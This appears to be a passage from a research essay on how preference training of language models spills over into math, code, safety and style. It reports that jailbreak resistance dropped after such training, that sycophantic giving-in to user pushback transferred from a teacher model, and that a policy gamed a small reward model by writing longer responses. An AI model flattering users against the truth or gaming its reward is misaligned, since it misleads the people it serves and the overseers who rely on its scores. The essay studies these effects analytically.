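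The sample pairs also suggest what the student may have learned. In the cupcake problem, the 3B model gets the correct answer, 4, while the 1.5B model leaves out the teacher and the aide and gets 6. In a yes-or-no question about a short story, both models answer correctly, but only the 3B model explains why. A student trained on many pairs like the second one would learn to write out its reasoning, and a math gain from that habit would be elicitation. The team gives no pass@k results for math, which could settle whether the gain was elicitation.

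Longer answers are a less likely explanation, since the chosen answers in the best dataset were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777). The team suspects that the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. If so, the student may have learned, in part, to avoid repeating itself.

### Quality as a direction in parameter space

How can two bad teachers improve a better student? Geng and colleagues answer this with a theorem about logistic regression, a far simpler model that sorts points into two classes. Each input x is a random vector in d dimensions, and a hidden vector θ* fixes the correct label: 1 if x lies on one side of a plane, 0 if it lies on the other. The student θ₀, the better teacher θ_c and the worse teacher θ_r are vectors too. The skill of each is its cosine α with θ*, and its accuracy is

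1 − arccos(α) / π.

A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy, and a cosine of 0 means guessing.

For each input, the student learns to prefer θ_c's label to θ_r's. If the teachers agree, nothing changes. If they disagree, the student moves toward the label that θ_c gave. Averaged over all inputs, these steps point along

v = θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖.

Here, quality is a direction in the space of the model's parameters, not in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The component of v in the direction of θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever θ_c is the better teacher, no matter how bad both teachers are.

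The rest of v is error, and the error can outweigh the useful part. Suppose θ₀ has length 1 and takes a small step along v. Its cosine with θ* changes at the rate

⟨v, θ*⟩ − α₀⟨θ₀, v⟩.

The first term is α_c − α_r. The inner product in the second can be split into a part along θ*, equal to α₀(α_c − α_r), and a part perpendicular to θ*, called the overlap here. Substituting both gives the condition for improvement:

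κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · overlap > 0.

The overlap is positive when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does. Training then reinforces those errors. Errors that both teachers share to the same degree cancel out.

For example, a student with α₀ = 0.8 and teachers with α_c = 0.5 and α_r = 0.3 have accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. The useful term is 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072. An overlap of 0.1 subtracts 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so κ = −0.008 and the update makes the student worse. κ is zero at an overlap of 0.09.

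The likelihood of an overlap of 0.09 depends on the number of dimensions, d. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.77 / √(d − 1). With 100 dimensions, about one pair of teachers in eight would fail. With 2,000, a pair would fail only if its overlap were more than five standard deviations from zero. This is the main reason for the team's result that, in high dimensions, most pairs of teachers that differ in skill will improve the student.

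Language models have billions of parameters, but their errors are hardly random. The models learn from much of the same web text, and those from one family may share training data and methods. We cannot use the theorem to determine how much the errors of real models overlap.

The theorem also gives little information about the size of the gains. If all the errors in the example are unrelated, stopping at the best point raises the student's cosine only from 0.800 to 0.802, which adds about 0.1 points of accuracy. Training for much longer turns the student toward v, and its accuracy drops to about 55%. So the theorem explains why a strong student can improve at all and why stopping early matters, but it does not explain a 7-point gain on GSM8K.

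The theorem's main limitation for explaining spillovers is that it has only one θ*, and so only one skill. With several skills, each would need its own θ* and κ. The same v could then improve math but damage safety, so this account is less simple than the shared helpfulness direction.

### When stronger answers hurt

Geng's team also trained the Tülu student on all 21 possible pairings of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The student did better as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps made little difference. Improving the chosen answers also made little difference once they were about as good as the student's own. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones beat SFT on the 72B model's answers.

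The student got worse in two pairings, where it was trained to prefer a 72B model's answers over those of a 32B or a 14B model. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely, which the DPO loss allows. The team hypothesizes that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes two good answers less likely, the rejected one slightly more so, and shifts probability to other answers.

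That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Training on pairs that ranked 32B answers over 14B answers did not lower the student's score below its starting point, although those answers were also far better than its own. The logistic-regression model suggests that another factor may be a small difference in skill between two very good teachers, which leaves a small useful term. If the gap in the worked example shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, the useful term falls to 0.018 and an overlap of just 0.0225 cancels it.

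Model size can also be a poor guide to which answer is better. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), which combines lessons from several such pairings, checked size-based labels against known answers. When exactly one answer in a pair was right on a reasoning task, the larger model had written it only about two-thirds of the time. In most pairs both answers were wrong, so correctness could not rank them. The study also found that a 7B-over-3B pairing from the ZeroSearch family failed to improve a stronger student.

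### Reasoning traces

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B, whose answers include long chains of working. The teachers were two models from the s1 family, with the 7B model's traces chosen over the 3B model's. This time the 7B teacher was clearly weaker than the student on hard math, scoring 18.5% on AIME 2024 against the student's 61.0%.

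SFT on the 7B traces made the student worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1 traces whose answers a program had checked for correctness. This supports the hypothesis better than Tülu's MATH score does. However, all the training problems were math, so the math gain was targeted.

Any spillover went from math to science and code, rather than into math. As the team replaced s1-7B with stronger teachers of up to 49 billion parameters, math scores hardly changed, while science and programming scores kept rising. The science tests include some math, but the coding gains are harder to explain that way.

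The team then asked whether the student was learning from correct answers or from something else in the traces. They built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected traces. Nemotron-4B wrote every trace. Every set raised the average math score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the set that preferred incorrect traces to correct ones. The set that preferred correct traces to incorrect ones raised it the most.

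Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That fits the delta learning hypothesis, but the experiment also allows a less favorable explanation. Reversing the pairs in the Llama control turned a gain into a loss, whereas reversing the correctness labels in this experiment still gave a gain. Perhaps the traces with wrong answers were otherwise just as good, or almost any DPO training on these traces helps a little. A control that reversed the quality of the reasoning would distinguish between these explanations.

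Their last experiment does point to reasoning quality. A judge model rated each trace on five qualities, such as arithmetic and whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in any one quality gave hard-math scores within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500 pairs. Coherence between steps was the most reliable criterion for choosing pairs, but it is hard to separate from coherence of the overall plan, because 87% of the top 1,000 pairs were the same on both measures.

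### Use in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 adopted the method for their reasoning models, Olmo 3 Think. SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B had started to make their model worse, so they paired the same kind of traces with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO instead.

| Test | 7B, SFT | 7B, after DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
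| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 |

The AIME scores average 32 attempts per question, and *Olmo 3* gives a typical standard deviation between runs of about 0.5 points for AIME 2024, so gains of 2.5 to 5 points are unlikely to be sampling noise. Leaked questions are also an unlikely cause, since the developers removed prompts that matched their tests. But 9.7% of the prompts were math and 11.7% were code, so the training was at least partly aimed at these skills. More than a tenth of the prompts were about following precise instructions, yet instruction following fell in both models, so preference training evidently doesn't always improve the skills it targets.

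The same data works less well on some models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, though the same recipe caused no such drop in an ordinary model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning, a more modest result than Olmo 3's.

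### Other traits that come along

If a student learns the difference between two teachers, it should learn all of that difference, including the unwanted parts. The safety results in Geng and colleagues' appendix are a first test of this. They cover six benchmarks, three for refusing unsafe requests and three for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Higher scores are better on all six.

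| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Safety average | Chosen teacher's jailbreak resistance | Rejected teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT start) | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 | – | – |

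Refusal scores barely changed, but jailbreak resistance fell in every run. The dataset with the best overall average had the worst safety result. Among the three weak datasets, those that produced larger gains on GSM8K also produced larger losses in safety. Three runs on the same prompts are too few to establish a trade-off, but this pattern is the opposite of what a shared helpfulness direction would predict.

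The team suggests that Qwen 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, passed that weakness on to the student. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the student trained on the Llama pair lost 8 points even though the chosen teacher was harder to jailbreak than the rejected one. The team also suggests that the Tülu 3 prompts partly caused the loss, which fits better because the original data caused a similar loss.

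The evidence is much stronger for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer correctly, then pushed back with replies such as "Are you sure?" The 7B Olmo 3 model without long reasoning switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. About half of its preference data paired a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B, and the 32B model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model.

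Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairings of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

The preference data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a judge model found about as much agreement with the user in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not help. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. This is a spillover in the strict sense, and a clearer one than any of the math gains, because the data did not cover the behaviour that changed.

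Style can come along in the same way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, start from the fact that a fixed pair of teachers has fixed habits. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers, and the rejected model in a share p_r. Someone who saw only that feature could then pick the chosen answer with accuracy

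½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

With shares of 90% and 30%, that is 80%, and collecting more data does not reduce it. The student can lower the DPO loss by learning the habit and ignoring answer quality. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier given only the formatting scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected answers for one pair of teachers, where 50% is chance, and separated them perfectly for another pair.

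The team used five different pairs of teacher models to rewrite the answers in a preference dataset, then trained OLMo-2-1B-SFT on each version. Training on the original data, which has answers from many models ranked by a judge, raised GSM8K by 6.3 points and the average of four tests by 4.8. The five single-pair versions raised GSM8K by 0.5 points on average and lowered the four-test average by 0.1. Most of the other student models they tried also did better when trained on the original data.

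This conflicts with the Tülu result, where a single pair matched the judged data. Curci and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and they used different teachers and students. They also discarded answers that ran into the length limit. If Geng's student improved partly by learning not to ramble, discarding those answers would have removed that source of improvement. Their evidence against style is also indirect, because they did not remove the style differences and retrain.

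As a remedy, they tried drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge. This worked better than the average single pair for three of four students. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points, compared with 0.8 from the average single pair and 3.8 from the original judged data.

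## NVIDIA's preference stage without math prompts

Nearly every preference dataset described so far contained some math, so a higher math score could come from practice. In 2025, NVIDIA reported two cases in which preference training meant to improve conversation also raised math and code scores. In the second, its researchers had first removed the math prompts.

The first case is LN-Super, a 49-billion-parameter model from the family described in NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). NVIDIA built it from Llama 3.3 and fine-tuned it on about 33 million synthetic examples, of which 67% were math and 31% code. After a short round of reinforcement learning on instruction following, NVIDIA trained it on preferences with RPO, a relative of DPO that also uses the size of the gap between two answers' scores. The prompts came from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human-rated answers, and a 70-billion-parameter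 reward model scored LN-Super's answers.

After two rounds of 500 steps each, LN-Super's Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1. Its scores also rose on all the other tests except IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as word limits. NVIDIA claims these gains only for LN-Super. The family's largest model, LN-Ultra, had just 30 steps of preference training.

Neither the prompts nor the reward model had been optimized for math, code or science, so the developers speculate that RLHF helped the model use knowledge and skills it already had. This elicitation explanation is plausible here because LN-Super had made only one pass through its fine-tuning data, although smaller runs suggested that three or four would work better. It may well have finished fine-tuning with math skills it used unreliably.

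The size of the effect is hard to judge, because NVIDIA doesn't give the individual math scores from just before and after RLHF. Between SFT and the final model, AIME 2025 rose from 50.0 to 60.0 and AIME 2024 from 63.3 to 67.5. But those gains also reflect the instruction-following stage, which NVIDIA credits with raising reasoning scores too, and a final step that merged several checkpoints. NVIDIA also chose checkpoints partly by their scores on reasoning tests, which favours the final model. With long reasoning switched off, the final model scored 74.0 on a 500-question sample of MATH, down from 76.8 after SFT.

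### How Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage worked

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a later NVIDIA project, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. Two of them, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, always reason at length before answering. The third, a "unified" 8B model, can also answer directly. All three went through SFT on millions of math and code solutions by DeepSeek-R1 models, then reinforcement learning in one domain at a time: human preferences, instruction following, math, competitive programming and software engineering. Preference training was the first reinforcement learning stage, so its effect is easy to separate from that of the other stages.

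The team built the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using the Bradley–Terry loss and 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 pairs came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. For each of the rest, the team rewrote a prompt to ask for something slightly different, had a newer version of DeepSeek-V3 answer the altered prompt, and marked that answer as rejected. The chosen answer was the older, weaker version's response to the original prompt. A reward model that simply favoured the stronger model's answers would rank these pairs incorrectly.

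For RLHF, the team used a subset of the reward model's own prompts, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They removed math and competitive programming prompts, reasoning that a reward model judges answers to these less reliably than a program that checks them.

The reward model scored only the final answer, so a model could earn a high reward even if its reasoning was messy or mistaken. If the reasoning never ended, however, the reward model received the whole unfinished text, which it usually scored low because its training data contained no such text. Responses were limited to 12,000 tokens. A separate penalty discouraged the models from switching to another language.

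Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. GRPO turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that response:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose seven responses finish and each gets a reward of 2, while the eighth hits the limit and gets −6. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.65. Each finished response has an advantage of 0.38, and the unfinished one has −2.65, which is seven times as large in magnitude. The advantage applies to every token in a response, so a 12,000-token failure has a large effect on the update. A prompt about holiday plans could therefore teach a model to stop rambling, and that habit could carry over to math.

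### Scores before and after

The team tested each model after SFT and again after about 800 to 900 steps of RLHF. LiveCodeBench v5 has 279 recent programming-contest problems, SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs to fix, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Test | 8B thinking | 8B unified | 14B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 → 86.4 | 83.6 → 86.1 | 86.9 → 88.4 |
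| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.6 → 70.3 | 59.2 → 70.2 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 → 33.3 | 26.1 → 28.2 | 34.5 → 38.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.2 → 67.3 | 63.5 → 66.8 | 68.3 → 71.3 |
| MMLU | 83.6 → 83.9 | 83.0 → 83.1 | 84.9 → 85.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 → 89.9 | 70.0 → 90.1 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| IFEval | 66.3 → 45.5 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 69.8 → 56.2 |

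For the 8B thinking model, AIME 2025 rose by 3.5 points, LiveCodeBench v5 by 10.7 and Arena-Hard by 18.2, while IFEval fell by 20.8. The most impressive side effect is the code gain, which was about 9 to 11 points in all three models. The 8B model later gained only 3.1 points from reinforcement learning on programming problems.

The math gain is much smaller. Each AIME score averages 64 attempts at 30 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most about 1.4 points from random sampling. The 8B thinking model's 3.5-point gain is probably more than sampling noise, but the 14B model's 0.7-point gain may not be. Small changes to the training recipe also affect the gain. In a separate comparison on AIME 2025, the unified 8B model gained 2.2 points with the standard recipe (from 72.8 to 75.0) and 1.0 point with a KL penalty and two other stabilizing measures (from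 72.8 to 73.8).

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gain. The LiveCodeBench problems were all published after the team's stated cutoff for training data, and the team had removed SFT examples that shared a run of nine words or symbols with a test question. A leak in Qwen3's pretraining data would have raised the scores before RLHF as well as after.

The IFEval losses are harder to reconcile with a shared helpfulness direction, because a model that had become more helpful in every way should not become so much worse at obeying instructions. Wang's team blame RLHF prompts that resembled IFEval's and a reward model that favoured qualities people like even when they conflicted with a strict constraint. Scores on IFBench, which tests less familiar kinds of constraints, rose slightly for all three models, suggesting that the damage was partly specific to IFEval. Bai's team had credited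 their code gains to better instruction following, and the IFEval losses also count against that explanation.

### Finishing in time

Wang and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains mainly to less repetition and verbosity. A model that keeps repeating itself will exhaust even a large test budget (64,000 tokens for AIME and LiveCodeBench). They say RLHF mostly shortened the reasoning on simpler questions, so more answers fit within the budget.

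Their main evidence is a breakdown of the unified 8B model's LiveCodeBench v6 results by difficulty. RLHF sharply reduced reasoning tokens, and accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. This fits their explanation, but also others. For example, a model that reasons better often needs fewer tokens because it tries fewer wrong approaches.

A simple calculation shows how much finishing in time could explain. Suppose a share u of answers never finish, and the rest are correct with probability a. The score is then

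(1 − u) · a.

If RLHF changed nothing except that every answer now finished, the score would rise to the earlier accuracy on finished answers alone. For this to explain the 8B thinking model's rise from 71.6 to 75.1 on AIME 2025, about 5% of its answers (1 − 71.6/75.1) would have had to be unfinished before RLHF. The rise from 59.6 to 70.3 on LiveCodeBench v5 would require about 15%.

These are minimum figures because they assume the rescued answers were as accurate as the others. The longest answers are usually to the hardest problems. If the rescued answers were only half as accurate, about 9% of answers on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench would have had to be unfinished.

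NVIDIA reports that small and medium-sized SFT models left 15–20% of AIME answers unfinished with a 32,000-token limit. The share at 64,000 tokens was presumably lower, though perhaps not by much, since an answer stuck in a loop will hit any limit. An unfinished share of 5–9% on AIME seems quite possible, so the whole math gain could come from more answers finishing in time. Explaining the code gain this way would require a high enough unfinished share that I expect something else contributed, but this remains a guess without a count of unfinished answers before and after RLHF.

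Later stages show that shorter reasoning does not always help.

| Stage (8B thinking model) | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.6 | 59.6 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| Human preferences | 75.1 | 70.3 | 89.9 | 45.5 |
| Instruction following | 72.3 | 69.0 | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| Math | 80.2 | 71.2 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Competitive programming | 81.8 | 74.3 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
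| Software engineering | 81.4 | 74.5 | 85.8 | 83.7 |

Instruction-following training shortened the reasoning again, and the AIME 2025 score fell by 2.8 points. In the unified model, the same stage cut token use on LiveCodeBench v6 by a further 20% and lowered accuracy by about half a point. Math training then raised scores partly by making the reasoning longer. Most likely, RLHF had already removed the unnecessary tokens, leaving few that could be cut without lowering scores.

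One result is hard to explain by the token budget alone. The team tried preference training on the unified model with only long reasoning, with only direct answers, and with half of each. The mixture gave the best overall results on math and code, although those tests used long reasoning only. Direct answers have no reasoning to shorten, so some of the benefit may have come from better answers in general.

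Anyone with enough computing power could settle much of this, because NVIDIA has released the unified 8B model's checkpoints from before and after RLHF. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, has already used them. Counting the unfinished answers at several token limits would show how much of the gain comes from finishing more answers. Comparing pass@1 with pass@64 would test the elicitation explanation.

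A second missing test is a control run that keeps the same prompts and 12,000-token limit but rewards only finishing. If math scores rose by the same amount, human preferences would have contributed little to the original gain.

### Math in the prompts and in the reward model

Removing the math prompts seems to have helped, since leaving them in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2% in early experiments. This makes it unlikely that the gain came from a few math questions that the filter missed. The result also agrees with the small GSM8K drop that Ivison's team saw when they added math and code prompts with their larger reward model.

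Wang's team attribute the loss to a reward model that scores math unreliably, but RLHF's 12,000-token limit could also be responsible. When the team later trained on math, 30–50% of responses initially exceeded a limit of 24,000 tokens, and lengths settled at around 16,000. Under the RLHF limit, responses to hard math problems would often have been cut off and given a low reward, even if the reasoning was sound. In the math stage, the team initially avoided penalties for overlong responses because they can cause a sharp drop in performance. The math prompts in the preference data were probably easier than those in the math stage, so the limit may have mattered less during RLHF. The next section describes an experiment that varies prompts and rewards separately, which gives better evidence of what each contributes.

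The choice of reward model made a difference of similar size. The team trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used them on an older 7B reasoning model, AceReason-Nemotron. The 72B reward model led to AIME 2025 scores about 3% higher than the 7B one did. Code scores were within 1% of each other.

That might mean that a larger reward model is better at recognizing correct reasoning and so teaches some of it. Ivison's team also got higher GSM8K scores with a larger reward model. But the NVIDIA team noticed that with the 7B reward model, the policy (the model in training) learned to get higher rewards by writing longer responses, while with the 72B one, response length stayed much more stable. Style also influenced smaller reward models' scores more. The 3% gap could therefore come from tokens wasted with the 7B reward model, better judgement by the 72B one, or both. That gap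 is also not much larger than the variation between recipes. With the 7B reward model, three combinations of stabilizing measures gave AIME 2025 scores from 51.2 to 53.2.

The reward model was also trained on technical content. HelpSteer3 includes preference pairs about science, engineering and code, and the ratings in HelpSteer2 cover correctness as well as helpfulness. The underlying Qwen model had already learned math before it was trained on any of these pairs. The 72B model scored 98.4% on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher.

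So the reward could have favoured careful, correct answers on science questions, and the effect might have carried over to math. That would still be a spillover from the prompts, but it would depend on some technical knowledge in the reward model, not on conversational preferences alone.

The code gain is also harder to interpret because the team describes the RLHF data inconsistently. They write in one place that it had no math or code prompts, and in another that they removed prompts about math and competitive programming. If the narrower description is accurate, ordinary coding questions from HelpSteer3 may have stayed in. The rise on LiveCodeBench would then come partly from training on code, since a model that writes better everyday code should also do better in programming contests. The math gain is smaller but doesn't have this problem, because both descriptions exclude math prompts.

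### When preference training comes after reasoning training

Other developers have seen reasoning get worse. The Korean company NAVER trained *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) with verifiable rewards first and human preferences afterwards. NAVER observed a slight loss of the reasoning ability gained in the first stage, but gives no figures. It also points to a similar pattern in Alibaba's finished Qwen3 models.

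The two results are easier to reconcile if RLHF helps mainly by reducing waste. Before RLHF, NAVER's model had gone through about 400 steps of training to keep its reasoning within a stated number of tokens, so it had presumably already lost most of the repetition that RLHF removed from NVIDIA's models. With little repetition left to remove, RLHF would mainly do harm by training a well-tuned reasoning model toward a different goal.

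LN-Super also fits this pattern. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning for reasoning only on the larger LN-Ultra, so LN-Super had no such training before RLHF. In both of NVIDIA's positive cases, the preference stage came after SFT and at most a short run of instruction-following training.

Qwen3 is less direct evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, the second stage of its reinforcement learning covered all domains together, so preferences were only part of the reward. Alibaba also built the Qwen3 models to switch between long reasoning and direct answers. It later released separate models for the two modes, which had clearly better reasoning scores, so some of the loss may have come from combining them.

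To fix this, NAVER mixed examples with verifiable rewards and examples with preference rewards in each batch, which preserved the gains from both kinds of training. The reward model scored only the final response, as in NVIDIA's setup, but NAVER also used a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) to keep training stable.

In an early version, Wang's team used the opposite order, training on math and code before preferences and instructions. They found it better to start with preferences, because math training then began from a higher score and needed fewer steps.

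It is less clear whether training on preferences first raises the final math score. The team applied their math recipe to five different 8B checkpoints, and each reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. If the starting checkpoint has little effect on the final score, the preference stage mostly shortened the math training. However, the team doesn't say how many of the five had been through RLHF, and they describe starting from an RLHF model as crucial for good performance.

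### What changed in NVIDIA's 2026 models

NVIDIA's next model dropped this order. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Its training starts with instruction following, then moves to science questions and tool use, then distillation, and finally RLHF. The team argue that no order is best for every model. They moved instruction following to the front because it had lowered Arena-Hard scores, which a later preference stage could restore, while RLHF with their new reward model hardly affected instruction following.

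The preference stage also ran for only about 30 steps, down from 800, with a KL penalty of 0.03 to protect other abilities and a bonus for good, concise answers. Yang and colleagues report that it improved performance on creative writing and open-ended math and coding problems, as measured by Arena-Hard v2, without harming other areas. They do not claim a gain on AIME or similar tests.

The absence of such a claim is what we would expect if the token-budget explanation is right. The new model already scored around 92% on AIME 2025 after SFT, and its test budget was 131,000 tokens, twice as large as before, so probably few answers were still unfinished. But with so little room for improvement, a gain from better reasoning would also have been hard to see.

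The distillation stage gives another sign that shorter reasoning can be harmful. The team found that some training with verifiable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and could lower its math performance. To repair this, they used earlier checkpoints as teachers. The model writes an answer, and for each token y the teacher supplies the training signal

log π_teacher(y) − log π_student(y),

which is positive when the teacher finds that token more likely than the student does. The teacher for math was simply the SFT checkpoint. In a math-only comparison, about 30 steps of this raised AIME 2025 from 89.9 to 92.0, back to the teacher's level. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, the SFT model had wasted tokens and RLHF improved its math. By the second, the SFT model was the one to copy.

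NVIDIA's main model line also uses RLHF for conversation. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a large generative reward model, which reasons about answers before scoring them, to improve results on chat tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) applied RLHF after training on verifiable rewards and software engineering, with the stated aim of improving instruction following, robustness and interaction quality.

By mid-2026, NVIDIA had begun to train separate specialists. It reorganized the later training of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) around distillation from several teacher models. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it used RLHF to produce an "alignment teacher" with strong chat skills and measured the improvement on an internal chat benchmark. That training also included a small explicit penalty on reasoning length, so it no longer relied on a reward model's low scores for unfinished text to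 keep answers short.

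## An experiment that varies prompts and rewards separately

NVIDIA's researchers changed both the prompts and the source of the reward when they moved from preference training to math training. A math gain in the preference stage could have come from the conversational prompts or from a reward model that gives correct answers higher scores. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied prompts and rewards separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with no chat training, using the same algorithm (PPO), the same settings and 5,000 prompts each time.

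The prompts came from three sources. The math prompts were competition problems from the training set of MATH. The web prompts were questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering. The chat prompts were a random sample from UltraFeedback and included a request for cheap hotels in Hong Kong. The math and web prompts included an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, but the chat prompts did not.

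The experiment used two kinds of reward. One came from a verifier that compared the final answer with the known one, using fixed rules for math and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the web questions. The other came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which scored the whole response without access to the known answer. Chat prompts have no known answers, so only the reward model could score responses to them.

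Each run had 60 iterations. In each iteration, the model wrote one response of up to 3,072 tokens to each of 1,024 prompts. The runs used no KL penalty, and the model did no long reasoning before the answer.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
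| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH500, a 500-question sample of MATH, chat prompts with a reward model did about as well as math prompts with a verifier. The team trained one mixed configuration with two random seeds, and the scores differed by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 1.5 on AIME (averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams), so the five MATH500 results are effectively tied. The math run scored 2.6 points higher than the chat run on AIME, which is better evidence that math prompts help more. But when the team repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, the chat run scored higher on AIME (15.7 against 13.5).

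The runs differ much more clearly in open-ended quality. With a 2024 Qwen model as the judge, the chat run's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is twice the math verifier run's. The size of that lead depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the win rates fall to 21.9% for the chat run and 8.9% for the math verifier run.

The tie on math also depends on the training budget. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with a rule-based verifier on a different set of competition problems. Its average on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams rose from 11.4 to 22.4, while Yin's math run reached 16.0. The settings differed, but math training can evidently improve this model well beyond what Yin's run achieved in 60 iterations. Whether chat prompts would keep up over a longer run is unknown.

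### Reward models as judges of correctness

On the math prompts, training with the reward model raised MATH500 scores by 7.2 points without using any known answers, compared with 8.2 points for training with the verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode correctness as well as human preferences.

The reward model's training data supports that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports using 26 million preference pairs, most of them filtered or labelled automatically. A smaller set went to human annotators, who had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could also consult specialized math models.

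The resulting 8B reward model is good at judging math. On the math part of JudgeBench, a test with pairs of right and wrong answers, it picked the right answer 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at high effort. The scores suggest that this part has only 56 pairs, so the lead is one pair. On a larger test with answers to MATH and other benchmarks, the reward model was right 83.4% of the time. Rewards from such a model will usually favour correct solutions, even though its developers trained it on preferences.

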